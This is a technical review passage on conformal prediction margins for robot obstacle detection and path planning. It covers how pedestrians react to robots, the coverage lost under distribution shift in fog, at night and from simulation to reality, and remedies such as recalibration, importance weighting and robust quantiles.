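All these radii are calculated on the assumption that people walk the same way whatever the robot does. But a pedestrian may step aside for a robot that passes close by and ignore one that stays farther away. If engineers record pedestrians around a robot without margins, the errors reflect how people react to that robot. Adding a margin calculated from those errors changes the robot's path, which changes how the pedestrians move and therefore the errors. Recording again with this margin gives another margin, which changes the errors again.

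Scoring every sampled position deals with closed-loop shift among chairs but not with people's reactions, so Binny and Dixit repeat the calibration until the margin stops changing. To prevent large jumps, each round moves the margin only part of the way, 80% to 90% in their tests, towards the newly calculated value. They prove convergence under the condition

L_MPC · L_CP < 1.

L_MPC bounds how much the distribution of everyone's paths changes per unit change in the margin, and L_CP bounds how much the margin changes per unit change in that distribution. If the product of L_MPC and L_CP is 0.5, a margin that starts 40 centimetres from its final value is at most 20 centimetres away after one full update and at most 10 after two.

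This condition probably does not hold in general. Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but they measure change as an average distance, and a quantile can move much further than the average. Suppose the error is 1.00 metre in 10.5% of walks and 0.20 metres in the rest, so the margin for 90% coverage is 1.00 metre. If the error falls from 1.00 metre to 0.20 metres in 1% of all walks, the average change is 0.8 centimetres, but the margin drops by 80 centimetres. L_MPC can also be large, because a slightly wider margin may close a gap and send the robot round the other side of a person.

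In the tests, simulated vehicles all used the same type of planner to avoid one another. With two vehicles, only one used margins, and the allowed failure rate was 15%. With three, all used margins, and the allowed rate was 10%. A run succeeded if the robot reached its goal within 30 seconds and there were no collisions.

| Vehicles | Calibration | Collisions | Positions outside their region | Success |
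|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 43% | – | 57% |
| 2 | Once | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Repeated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Repeated, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97% |
| 3 | None | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| 3 | Once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Repeated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | Repeated, predictor retrained | 0% | 7.1% | 97% |

Calibrating once made the regions much larger than necessary with two vehicles, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other. With three vehicles, the regions missed four times as many positions as allowed. An engineer who calibrates once therefore cannot assume that reactions will make the regions too large rather than too small.

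Repeating the calibration brought the miss rate close to or below the target, and retraining the predictor each time gave the best success rates. But when Binny and Dixit continued past the stopping point with three vehicles and no retraining, the margins began to change again, so a margin that has stopped changing may still change later. The guarantee also applies only after the process converges. After the second round with two vehicles, 6.5% of runs still ended in a collision, a rate that is acceptable in a simulator but too high around people.

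### Allowing for the reaction in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, aim for safety in every round. They start with a radius r so large that the first plan is known to be safe. After running that plan many times, they calculate the conformal radius q from the observed errors. Before switching to a new plan, they add an allowance for the largest change in people's motion that the switch could cause. The new radius r′ must satisfy

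r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|,

where κ limits how many metres a person's path can shift per metre of change in the radius. This approach is called adversarially robust because it covers every shift up to that limit, including the worst one.

If q is below r, the smallest solution is r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ). With r = 2.00 metres, q = 0.80 metres and κ = 0.25, the new radius is 1.04 metres, including 0.24 metres to allow for the reaction. If q is above r, the radius has to grow to (q − κr)/(1 − κ). These formulas require κ < 1, and the proof that the radius converges requires κ < 1/3.

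In a simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, the radius settled at about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the 90% target. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues left out the allowance and set the new radius to q, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds before it recovered. This is probably because the pedestrian reacts little to a distant car, so q is small and the next plan brings the car much closer.

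In a second test, one drone flew among five others. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre in five updates. However, κ was 0.6, so the convergence proof did not apply. No method in the comparison led to a collision, so this test does not show that the allowance made the drone safer.

In practice, κ is hard to find. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive an upper bound on how strongly the car's controls can affect the pedestrian. For their own simulated pedestrian, the bound allows a 1 metre per second change in the car's velocity to shift the pedestrian by about 190 metres within five seconds, even when the two stay at least 0.8 metres apart. With a bound that loose, κ would be far above 1. They also propose estimating the sensitivity from data, but if the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

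The guarantee may not hold in every round, because each round has a 5% risk of an unlucky calibration set, and over 20 rounds these risks could add up to 100%. The theory also assumes that the robot fixes its whole sequence of controls before it starts, so it doesn't cover a robot that adjusts to what people do on the way.

Wang and colleagues (2026) predict how a pedestrian will react to the vehicle by giving their predictor the vehicle's planned controls as an input. The pedestrian's predicted path therefore changes with the plan, and a robust conformal bound has to cover only the part of the reaction that the predictor gets wrong.

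Results in more varied crowds are encouraging, though they do not establish a guarantee. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao and colleagues (2025) changed the pedestrians' speeds, changed their movement rules, and replaced individuals with groups. Their method, which uses conformal estimates of uncertainty, performed much better under all three changes than the methods they compared it with. They also ran it on a real robot in sparse and dense crowds.

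### Adding the detector's errors

Most of these guarantees assume known positions that a real robot would have to estimate. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues assume that the robot observes each agent's current position exactly. Binny and Dixit give their predictor the true past states of the other vehicles, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues include no detector. Vu and Nguyen come closest to real sensing because they include an error of about 1 centimetre in each observed position, but their planner receives every obstacle's size and never misses an obstacle.

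Small errors in measuring an obstacle's position can become large errors in predicting it. With the constant-velocity fit in Safe-Ballbot, independent errors of 1 centimetre in each coordinate lead to prediction errors of about 8.5 centimetres after 2.5 seconds, even if the obstacle moves in a straight line, and errors of 10 centimetres would lead to 85. A constant offset causes less prediction error because it leaves the estimated velocity unchanged. The margin a detector needs for chairs therefore does not determine how much its errors add to the prediction error.

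Engineers cannot combine the detector's and predictor's guarantees just by adding their failure rates if they calibrated the predictor on true positions but the robot feeds it detected ones. The new errors are then not exchangeable with the calibration errors, so a detector and a predictor each calibrated to a 10% failure rate may not give 80% coverage together. Adding the rates is valid in this case only if the planner considers every past path that the detector's regions allow, which would make the predicted regions much larger.

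Engineers can instead run both stages together on recorded scenes and measure only the final error against people's true positions, as they can for the conversion from pixels to metres. Missing one person then enlarges the regions around the others, just as missing a chair enlarges the other boxes. If people react to the robot, engineers also have to record and label new scenes for each round of calibration.

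Even then, the regions cover only people the robot could have seen. When the obstacles were chairs, the robot only had to stay out of unknown space, but a person can walk out of that space. At 1.4 metres per second, someone hidden behind a cupboard can be 3.5 metres into the free space by the end of a 2.5-second plan. The map's free space also goes out of date, because someone may now be standing on floor that was clear a moment ago. A planner that allowed for every hidden person would have to shrink the free space at walking speed wherever the camera was not looking, and in a furnished room there might soon be none left.

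## What happens to the guarantee when deployment differs from calibration?

The margin is fixed after calibration. If the detector's errors later grow, perhaps because the robot now works at night, the same margin covers fewer of them. The new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples, so coverage is no longer guaranteed to be at least 1 − ε. A weaker guarantee still holds, and it depends on how far the distribution of the errors has moved.

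### How much coverage a shift can cost

Let P be the distribution of the nonconformity score during calibration and Q its distribution in deployment. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A,

which is also the definition in *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024). It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap.

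With margin q, the enlarged box covers the obstacle exactly when the score is at most q. That is one of the events A, so its probability cannot differ between P and Q by more than the distance:

Q(S ≤ q) ≥ P(S ≤ q) − TV(P, Q).

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) derives the same bound for coverage averaged over calibration sets. If the new case is independent of the calibration examples, this marginal coverage is at least 1 − ε − TV(P, Q) in deployment, where TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions. With ε = 0.15 and a distance of 0.10, the guaranteed coverage falls from 85% to 75%, and the limit on the collision probability rises from 15% to 25%.

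The true loss is often smaller than the bound. In the following example, the margin is 0.50 metres, and we assume that the shift does not change the distribution of scores within each row.

| Score | Calibration | Deployment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 m | 60% | 50% | −10 |
| 0.25–0.50 m | 25% | 30% | +5 |
| 0.50–1.00 m | 10% | 5% | −5 |
| Over 1.00 m | 5% | 15% | +10 |

For a table like this, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 15 percentage points. Coverage falls by only 5 points, from 85% to 80%. The bound allows for a 15-point loss because it must cover the worst case, in which every error that changed moved from inside the margin to outside it.

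A tighter bound considers only events of the form "the score is at most t", since coverage is always such an event. The largest difference in probability over these events is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. In the table it is 10 points, because the share of scores up to 0.25 metres falls from 60% to 50%. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) proves coverage bounds based on this distance and notes that it is often much smaller than total variation. As an extreme example, suppose one team rounds its errors to whole centimetres and another to the half-centimetres in between. The two sets of scores share no values, so the total variation distance is 1 and the first bound guarantees nothing, although the errors are practically the same.

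Both distances compare scores, and a large change in the images may leave the scores almost unchanged. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), which proves a more general version of the total variation bound, calls this an important point.

### Why new images do not reveal the distance

To use either bound, an engineer has to know the distribution of scores in deployment. But computing a score requires the obstacle's true position, which the robot's own recordings do not include.

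More recordings would not help. A depth camera could return exactly the same images in two buildings even if, in one of them, some of the apparently empty floor was behind glass panels that the camera does not register. The detector would then give the same outputs in both buildings but make different errors, so no calculation from the images alone could tell which building the robot is in. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that the size of a shift cannot be known without prior knowledge.

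Unlabelled data can limit the possible scores when there are only a few possible labels. Correia and Louizos note that a classifier gives a score for every label, so the true label's score must lie between the smallest and the largest. They use this range to bound the coverage loss, averaged over all values of ε. But the range can be wide. If a map gives a floor cell a 3% probability of being occupied, and the score is one minus the probability of the true label, the score is 0.03 if the cell is free and 0.97 if it is occupied. The range is wider still for boxes, because the required margin is zero if the obstacle lies inside the box and several metres if the detector missed a chair across the room.

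If the detector's errors depend on the image in the same way as before, the scores cannot have shifted further than the images have. The distance between the old and new images therefore also limits the loss of coverage, but this limit can be too loose to be useful because images nearly always differ. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real pictures of the same arena for search-and-rescue robots. A simple classifier that used only the average and spread of each colour ranked a real picture above a simulated one 99.9% of the time. This implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.95, and subtracting 0.95 from any coverage target leaves almost no guaranteed coverage.

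### A failure hidden in the average

Suppose a delivery robot's calibration set consists of 95% clear and 5% foggy environments. The margin covers the obstacles in 89% of the clear environments and 10% of the foggy ones. Average coverage is

0.95 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 85%,

which meets the target. In a month when half the environments are foggy, it is

0.50 × 0.89 + 0.50 × 0.10 = 49.5%.

The detector and the margin work as well in each kind of weather as they did before, and only the share of fog has changed. The resulting coverage is consistent with the bound. The total variation distance between the calibration and deployment score distributions is 0.45 times the distance between the clear and foggy ones, so it is at most 0.45, and coverage could not have fallen below about 40%.

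The 85% coverage guarantee is of little use on a foggy morning, even if fog is as common in deployment as in the calibration set. Fog lasts for hours rather than occurring independently on each run, so all of the robot's runs that morning take place in it. Over a year, the robot would have about 18 foggy days with 10% coverage, while its average coverage stayed at 85%. Marques and Berenson (2024) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Dynamics Uncertainty via Local Conformal Calibration* that marginal coverage has limited value for robots partly because it can fail badly in conditions that are under-represented in the calibration data.

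An engineer with 400 calibration environments could discover the problem by sorting them by weather. About 20 would be foggy, and the margin would fail in about 18 of those. But the engineer would first have to think of fog and record which environments had it. A condition that occurs in 0.5% of environments would appear only about twice in the calibration set, which is too few to estimate coverage reliably.

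Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) ran the object detector YOLOv8x on 889 traffic photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and sand (*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*). They used conformal risk control to choose a confidence threshold meant to limit the average share of missed objects per image to 20%. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1% in fog and exceeded the limit there in 98% of 200 random splits of the data, even though fog made up 256 of the 889 photographs. When they calculated a separate threshold for each condition, the detector missed between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition.

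Experiments with image classifiers show the same effect when only the mix of data types changes. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025), the test environments combined 26 types of data in random proportions, and standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target in some of those environments.

### What can change

Fog becoming more common is only one kind of calibration mismatch. The others can be sorted by what changes between calibration and deployment.

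| What changes | Example | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of conditions | More fog than in the calibration set | The errors typical of fog become more common |
| Appearance | Night instead of day | Objects vanish from the output, and some boxes become less accurate |
| Sensor or mounting | A knock turns the camera by 2 degrees | All boxes move sideways |
| Object types | A walking frame, unlike anything in the training data | The object vanishes or gets the wrong class |
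| Labelling | Annotators outline only the visible part of a chair | The measured errors are too small |
| Simulation or reality | Calibration in computer-generated rooms | Several of these changes at once |

A missing box is a bigger problem than a slightly less accurate one because the margin often has some slack. If the margin is 0.75 metres and a box that used to be 0.50 metres short is now 0.60 metres short, the enlarged box still covers the obstacle. If a chair has no box at all, the margin needed to cover it may jump to three metres, which is much more than the 0.75 metres available.

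If the camera has turned since calibration, the boxes mostly become inaccurate. A 2-degree turn shifts a box by 14 centimetres at a distance of 4 metres, and this adds to the detector's usual error. The shift is in the same direction for every obstacle, so the robot can't remove it by averaging repeated observations.

A detector is more likely to miss unfamiliar objects. Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, distinguish between unusual examples of a known class, such as a concrete mixer among trucks or a seated person among standing ones, and objects that belong to no known class, such as a traffic cone. A detector may still draw a box around the concrete mixer, though the box may not fit. It may well miss the traffic cone, because it has no class for cones.

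Labelling errors can spoil the calibration without affecting the detector. If annotators leave out the hidden half of a chair, the calibration measures how well the boxes cover the visible half, and the margin will be too small for the whole chair. When Diet and colleagues converted the three-dimensional boxes in a set of Canadian winter driving scenes into image boxes, some came out far too large or in the wrong place, so they relabelled 1,000 images each of cars and pedestrians by hand. They also found that two common driving datasets defined their object classes so differently that only cars and pedestrians matched.

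Statisticians also classify shifts by what changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and truth stays the same. In label shift, the frequencies of the true answers change. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, as when the same depth image now comes from a scene with a glass panel that the sensor missed. The distinction matters because many remedies work for only one type of shift.

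A shift can also undermine assumptions unrelated to the detector. Marques and Berenson give the example of a wheeled robot modelled as if its wheels never slipped, which is reasonable at low speed on dry pavement but not on a slippery surface. Rain may therefore lengthen the robot's stopping distance while also making obstacles harder to detect.

### Detectors in bad weather and at night

Diet and colleagues tested how weather affects the accuracy of boxes. They gave three networks images that were 256 pixels wide and contained one main object, so the networks always returned a box. In normal conditions, the networks named about 94% of the objects correctly and misplaced the box edges by about 6 pixels on average. In simulated heavy rain, classification accuracy could fall below 80% and the edge error could exceed 10 pixels. Heavy rain harmed classification more than localisation, and heavy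 fog did the reverse. A margin calibrated in clear weather may therefore be too small in fog even if the detector still finds and names every object.

A complete detector can also miss objects. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 images of clear daytime driving and tested them on another dataset, recorded in fog, rain and snow and at night. They measured mean average precision, a standard score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are correct. The table gives the range of losses in this score across the five detectors, then the pedestrian results for one of them, YOLOv8m.

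| Condition | Loss of mean average precision | Pedestrians found | Pedestrian boxes that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | – | 54% | 74% |
| Fog | 0–3% | 46% | 70% |
| Rain | 19–35% | 41% | 72% |
| Snow | 16–24% | 48% | 74% |
| Night | 50–63% | 32% | 78% |

At night, YOLOv8m missed two thirds of the pedestrians. It drew far fewer pedestrian boxes than by day, although those it drew were correct slightly more often. The smallest detector, YOLOv8n, did even worse on buses at night, finding 5 of 57 (9%), compared with 49% on clear days.

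The average is again misleading for fog. YOLOv8n's score for pedestrians fell by 13%, but its overall score did not fall because its score for buses rose enough to make up the difference. That rise is based on only 23 buses.

The new dataset came from a different project, so the cameras and roads probably changed along with the weather, and Mahin and colleagues are too confident in attributing the whole loss to the weather. Their score is also limited as evidence about margins, because it accepts any box whose overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. A box around a chair 60 centimetres wide could be 20 centimetres too far to one side and still count as correct. The score could therefore stay the same while the errors that the margin has to cover grow much larger.

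Taylor and colleagues came closer to testing the guarantee itself by calibrating a confidence threshold on clear days and using it at night. The limit was again 20% missed objects, but at night the detector missed 28% to 36%. Because the share of missed objects always lies between 0 and 1, its average cannot differ between two conditions by more than the total variation distance between them. The distance between clear days and the worst night condition was therefore at least 0.16.

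No threshold could have recovered all the missing objects. Taylor and colleagues kept every box with a confidence of at least 0.001, but 11% to 18% of objects still had no matching box.

### From simulation to a real arena

Argüello Ron and colleagues tested two networks on 52 simulated and 72 real pictures of the search-and-rescue arena. One network, a version of YOLO, assigns a class to individual pixels but leaves a pixel unlabelled if its confidence is too low. It labelled 6.0% of the pixels in the simulated pictures and 1.0% in the real ones. Among the labelled pixels that could be checked, accuracy rose from 54% to 98.5%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 45 percentage points to 3.5. An engineer who looked only at accuracy and confidence would miss the drop in labelled pixels and conclude that the network worked much better in reality.

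The fall from 6% to 1% does not measure how many obstacles the network missed. Most of the fall came from one class specific to this kind of arena, and the study does not report what share of the pixels should have had a label. In addition, many of the classes are types of ground, such as grass and gravel, rather than obstacles.

The other network classifies small patches of ground, and for this one the team did transfer a conformal threshold from simulation to reality. The standard method returned all five possible classes for every patch, so coverage was 100% in both settings but the sets were useless, like treating the whole room as blocked. The score caused this, because 87% of the calibration scores were practically equal to the highest possible value, which put the threshold there too. Argüello Ron and colleagues point out that the same thing happened on simulated pictures, so the shift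 to reality did not cause it.

They then softened the network's extreme confidences, which shrank the sets slightly, to an average of about four of the five classes. With a target of 90%, coverage was 86.2% on simulated patches and 93.0% on real ones. The shortfall in simulation is surprising because nothing had shifted there. One likely reason is that the 8,058 simulated test patches came from only 52 pictures, so they contain much less independent information than 8,058 unrelated patches would. They also chose the amount of softening on the same pictures that they used to set the threshold, which breaks exchangeability. Coverage did not fall on the real patches, even though the real pictures were almost perfectly distinguishable from simulated ones, but sets that include about four of the five classes have little chance of missing the correct one.

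### Why the robot gets no warning

Nothing in the detector's output marks where a box is missing. As Taylor and colleagues write, "a miss leaves no trace at run time". Misses also make the map look better, because fewer boxes leave more free space and the planner finds shorter routes through it. A drop in the number of boxes could be a hint, but a room with little furniture produces the same drop.

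The confidences of the remaining boxes may not help either. For YOLOv8m, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.0 percentage points on clear days and 1.4 at night, even though the detector missed most of the pedestrians at night. The gap covers only the boxes that the detector draws, so it doesn't count missed pedestrians. For two other detectors, the gap did widen at night, from 20 to 26 points and from 44 to 58, but calculating it requires labelled images, which the robot doesn't have.

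Methods designed to estimate uncertainty can also fail under shift. Diet and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark of image classifiers in which none of the methods showed a reasonable increase in uncertainty under shift, and the models became more confident as the shift grew. If a margin is scaled by an uncertainty estimate that does not rise at night, the margin will not widen as the errors grow.

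Even recognising the deployment conditions can be hard. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from camera images, but their estimators could not reliably detect fog, the condition in which their single threshold failed.

### Shifts that do little harm

Some shifts leave coverage intact or raise it. If engineers calibrate in cluttered rooms and the robot works in tidy ones, the scores get smaller, so the margin covers more cases than before, even though the total variation distance may be large. In the tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLOv8m found 77% of cars in snow and 76% on clear days. A new wall colour that changes every pixel of a colour image may leave a depth camera largely unaffected. An alarm that goes off whenever the images look different would therefore often stop the robot unnecessarily.

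Lost coverage does not always lead to collisions. Rahaman and colleagues simulated a car in a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents, in ten test environments that differed increasingly from the calibration environment. A planner with fixed calibration lost coverage. It collided frequently when it planned its whole route at the start, but less often when it replanned at every step, even where coverage was poor. Collisions happened only when the other agents moved far outside their predicted regions.

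This protection probably does not extend to objects that the detector misses. The simulated planner received the true positions of the other agents at each step, so it could correct its earlier predictions. But a detector that misses a dark chair at night will probably miss it again in the next image, which is taken from nearly the same place.

### What the CODA result shows

Ries and colleagues' detector was trained on ordinary driving images from BDD, but its enlarged boxes still exceeded their guaranteed coverage on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. This result may seem to contradict the discussion above.

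Although the detector was trained on a different domain, the guarantee still applied because Ries and colleagues calibrated it on about 3,900 boxes from CODA itself. The calibration and test boxes came from a random split of CODA, which makes them exchangeable. The result shows that a detector can be calibrated for a domain it was not trained on, but not that margins from one domain work in another. Because the boxes were exchangeable, Ries and colleagues are mistaken to cite CODA as an illustration of what happens when exchangeability fails.

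The enlarged boxes overlapped the true ones about as well on CODA as on BDD, which suggests that the shift did not make the margins much larger. The shift did show among objects that the detector had located badly, where the enlarged boxes completely contained a smaller share on CODA than on the other two datasets.

The test also left out the objects that the detector was most likely to miss. It included only detected objects from the eight classes that CODA shares with BDD, so a strange object on the road outside these classes could not lower the measured coverage.

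A direct test would apply the margins calculated on BDD to CODA and count how many of the true boxes they cover. Ries and colleagues do not report this. For robots, the closest measurement comes from Sundarsingh and colleagues, whose label sets fell about ten percentage points short of their target coverage in a test at dusk and dawn.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that, with the original calibration, label sets missed their coverage target on images from a shifted domain. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from that domain, without changing the classifier, restored coverage to the target.

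## What can restore the guarantee, and what does each remedy assume?

The medical classifier met its target again because the researchers had 1,000 labelled images from the new domain. Labels from the place where the robot works are also the most reliable remedy for obstacle detection, but they are expensive. Most alternatives need fewer labels or none, but they assume something about how conditions have changed or rely on feedback while the robot works.

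### Recalibrating where the robot works

To recalibrate, engineers keep the detector, measure its errors in a sample of the new rooms, and compute a new margin with the usual rank formula. The full guarantee returns if the sampled rooms are exchangeable with the ones the robot will enter. With ε = 0.15, six rooms are enough for a finite margin. With 29 rooms, an engineer who uses the largest error as the margin can be 99% sure of at least 85% coverage, because 0.85²⁹ is just under 1%.

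The main work is labelling each room. In a real building, someone has to record where every obstacle is, including any glass the camera does not register, and then run the detector from all the sampled positions. A simulator does both automatically. The new margin is also valid only while conditions stay the same. For example, errors measured in a care home in June are a poor guide to errors in the same corridors on a dark December afternoon.

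Engineers can prepare for changes they foresee by calibrating a separate margin for each condition. This guarantees

P(the region covers every obstacle | condition c) ≥ 1 − ε

for each condition c, so a foggy morning has the same guarantee as a clear one. The number of examples grows quickly, however. Four kinds of weather, day and night, and two kinds of floor make 16 combinations, which at 29 environments each would require 464.

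The separate confidence thresholds of Taylor and colleagues met the 20% limit on missed objects both at night and in bad weather, but they let through many false alarms, especially at night. The detector drew between 1.6 and 6.2 false boxes per image in fog, rain, snow and sand, and between 43 and 117 at night. A robot that treated 117 false boxes as occupied space would probably not find a path. No threshold could have limited misses to 10%, because more than a tenth of the objects had no matching box.

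Taylor and colleagues therefore propose letting the user choose λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. A second model estimates the probability p that each box contains a real object. Keeping a box adds 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it adds p misses, which count as λp false alarms. The rule therefore keeps a box if p ≥ 1/(1 + λ), which is a cut-off of 9.1% when λ = 10. The rule can be applied without knowing the weather, but it does not limit the share of objects missed. The team plans to add such a limit through conformal calibration. In fog, 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off contained real objects, so the estimated probabilities were too low and the rule discarded some boxes it should have kept.

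Separate margins or thresholds also require the robot to recognise the current condition, which it cannot do reliably in fog. When an object's class is uncertain, Timans and colleagues calibrate a set of possible classes and use the largest margin for any class in the set. A robot could do the same with weather conditions, but the rate at which the set omits the true condition would then add to ε.

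### Groups learned from images

Engineers do not have to name the conditions themselves. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, let an algorithm find groups of similar situations. Their method, OCULAR, calibrates errors in predicting the robot's own motion, for example on ice, and assumes that the robot sees obstacles perfectly. It works in four steps:

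1. Convert each camera image into a map of the ground ahead, labelled by type of surface.
2. Compress this map into six numbers with a neural network, and add the robot's velocity and its chosen acceleration.
3. Train a decision tree that splits the situations into groups with similar prediction errors.
4. Calibrate a separate threshold for each group, using data that played no part in training the network or the tree.

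Marques and Berenson tested OCULAR on four simulated maps with patches of slippery floor. For each map, OCULAR used data only from the other three, while a standard method with a single threshold used data from the test map itself. The target was 90%.

| Method | Coverage on normal floor | Coverage on slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 90% | 6% |
| Single threshold | 100% | 62–72% |
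| OCULAR | 91% | 91–94% |

In 30 runs on each map, the robot always reached its goals without a collision when it used OCULAR, and never did when it used the single threshold. With that threshold, the regions on normal floor were at least 40 times as large as necessary, so every path the planner considered seemed to hit something.

The guarantee covers one 0.05-second step and assumes that the test data are exchangeable with the calibration data. That assumption is doubtful for a new map, because the roughly 200,000 calibration examples come from only three maps, and examples from one map resemble each other more than they resemble examples from a fourth. This problem did not arise in the tests because the slippery floor followed the same equation on every map. Marques and Berenson also report that some settings of the network and the tree produce groups with too little coverage.

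The same steps could sort rooms by how badly a detector is likely to do, perhaps separating dark rooms from bright ones. But a decision tree assigns every input to some group, so if the robot enters a smoke-filled room and the calibration data contain no smoke, the tree still returns a margin, calibrated on rooms that happen to have similar input values.

### Counting some calibration examples more than others

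Sometimes the calibration set contains the right conditions in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by weighting the examples. The weight of an input x, such as an image or a weather report, is

w(x) = (probability of x in deployment) / (probability of x in calibration).

Each calibration example then gets the share

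pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(x_N) + w(x_new)),

and the margin is the smallest score q for which the shares of all examples with scores up to q add up to at least 1 − ε. The remaining share belongs to the new case, whose score the robot does not know and which therefore counts as infinite. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary rank formula.

In the delivery robot example, 5% of the calibration environments were foggy, but half of the environments in one month were. Each foggy calibration environment therefore gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10, and each clear one gets 0.50/0.95 = 0.53. Of 400 calibration environments, the 20 foggy ones together count as much as the 380 clear ones. The old margin failed in 18 of the 20 foggy environments, but the new one can fail in at most five, since six would exceed the allowed 15% of the total weight.

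Average coverage is again at least 85%, but it rests on less evidence. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this loss of reliability and gives a common rule of thumb for the effective number of examples, (Σw)²/Σw². Here it equals 76, so the 400 environments provide about as much evidence as 76 unweighted ones. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves coverage bounds for the calibration set actually drawn. These bounds depend on the spread of the weights and on the average weight over the fraction ε of deployment cases with the largest weights. A single scene with a very large weight therefore does less damage than a bound based on the maximum weight would suggest. Engineers can again have a chosen level of confidence in the result if they raise the coverage level by an explicit amount.

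The method cannot make up for conditions that the calibration set lacks. If no calibration environment could have been foggy, the weight of a foggy one is 0.50 divided by zero, so the new case takes all the weight and the margin is infinite. An infinite margin would at least stop the robot, but engineers usually have to estimate the weights, for instance by training a classifier to tell calibration images from deployment images. Such a classifier may well return a finite weight for a foggy image, and the robot would then drive on with a margin that has no guarantee. Estimated weights also work poorly when the two sets of images are easy to tell apart, as they were for the search-and-rescue arena, because almost all the weight would fall on the few simulated images that look most real.

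The weights correct only for covariate shift, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, so they do not account for changes in the errors when the inputs stay the same. Suppose a knock turns the camera by two degrees and the images look much as before. The weights all stay close to 1, so the margin hardly changes, although every box is now in the wrong place. The weights and margin also hardly change when a glass panel leaves no trace in the depth image.

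*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, by Stanton, Liu and colleagues, extends weighting to shifts that a system causes by choosing its own inputs. It shows that valid weights exist for any joint distribution of the data, and it derives usable ones for several rounds of feedback, again assuming that the distribution of the truth given the input does not change. The experiments cover protein design and the choice of training data. Applying the method to a robot would require knowing how likely the planner was to visit each calibration view, and a planner that always takes the same route has zero probability of visiting most of them.

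### A margin for every shift up to a chosen size

Robust conformal prediction does not need to know how the conditions have changed, only by how much at most. Since coverage can fall by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new scores, an engineer who expects a distance of at most r can compensate in advance by taking the quantile at level

1 − ε + r.

With ε = 0.15 and a radius of r = 0.10, the margin is the 95% quantile of the calibration scores. For 400 calibration rooms, this raises the margin from the 341st smallest score to the 381st. In the example with 19 chairs, a target of 90% and a radius of 0.05 would raise it from 0.52 to 0.88 metres.

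At r = 0.15, the level reaches 100% and the margin becomes infinite, so the robot would have to treat the whole room as occupied and could not move. More data would not help, because a shift of that size could give 15% of the rooms errors larger than any finite margin. In the tests by Taylor and colleagues, the shift from clear days to the worst night condition exceeded 0.15.

Total variation is a crude measure for small displacements. A camera turned by two degrees moves every box by up to about 18 centimetres at a distance of five metres. This changes nearly every score slightly, so the distance could be close to 1. Aolaritei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use two limits instead. Every score may change by up to η, and a share ρ of the scores may change by any amount. Rahaman and colleagues restate the resulting margin as

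quantile at level (1 − β + ρ), plus η, where β = ε + (ε − ρ − 2)/N.

The last term of β is a small correction for the size of the calibration set. For the turned camera, suppose η is 0.18 metres and up to 5% of rooms change in some other way. With ε = 0.15 and N = 400, the margin is the 362nd smallest score plus 0.18 metres.

This works well for boxes that are slightly out of place. When a box disappears, the score may jump by several metres, so the room has to count towards ρ. If this happens in 15% of the rooms, the margin is again infinite.

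The main difficulty is choosing the limits, because engineers cannot determine the size of the shift from unlabelled images. Rahaman and colleagues suggest treating the size as a tunable parameter or estimating it from some deployment data. But an engineer with enough labelled examples from the deployment site could recalibrate instead of guarding against shifts that have not happened.

### Generating calibration data for the current conditions

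Rahaman and colleagues want to keep the robust adjustment small by starting from data that already resemble the current conditions. They assume the robot can measure a quantity that tracks the shift, such as traffic density or visibility. A diffusion model, a type of network often used to generate images, learns how prediction errors depend on this quantity. During deployment, the robot measures the quantity, generates 500 to 1,000 artificial errors for the measured value, and computes its margin from them. It then enlarges the margin to allow for the difference between artificial and real errors.

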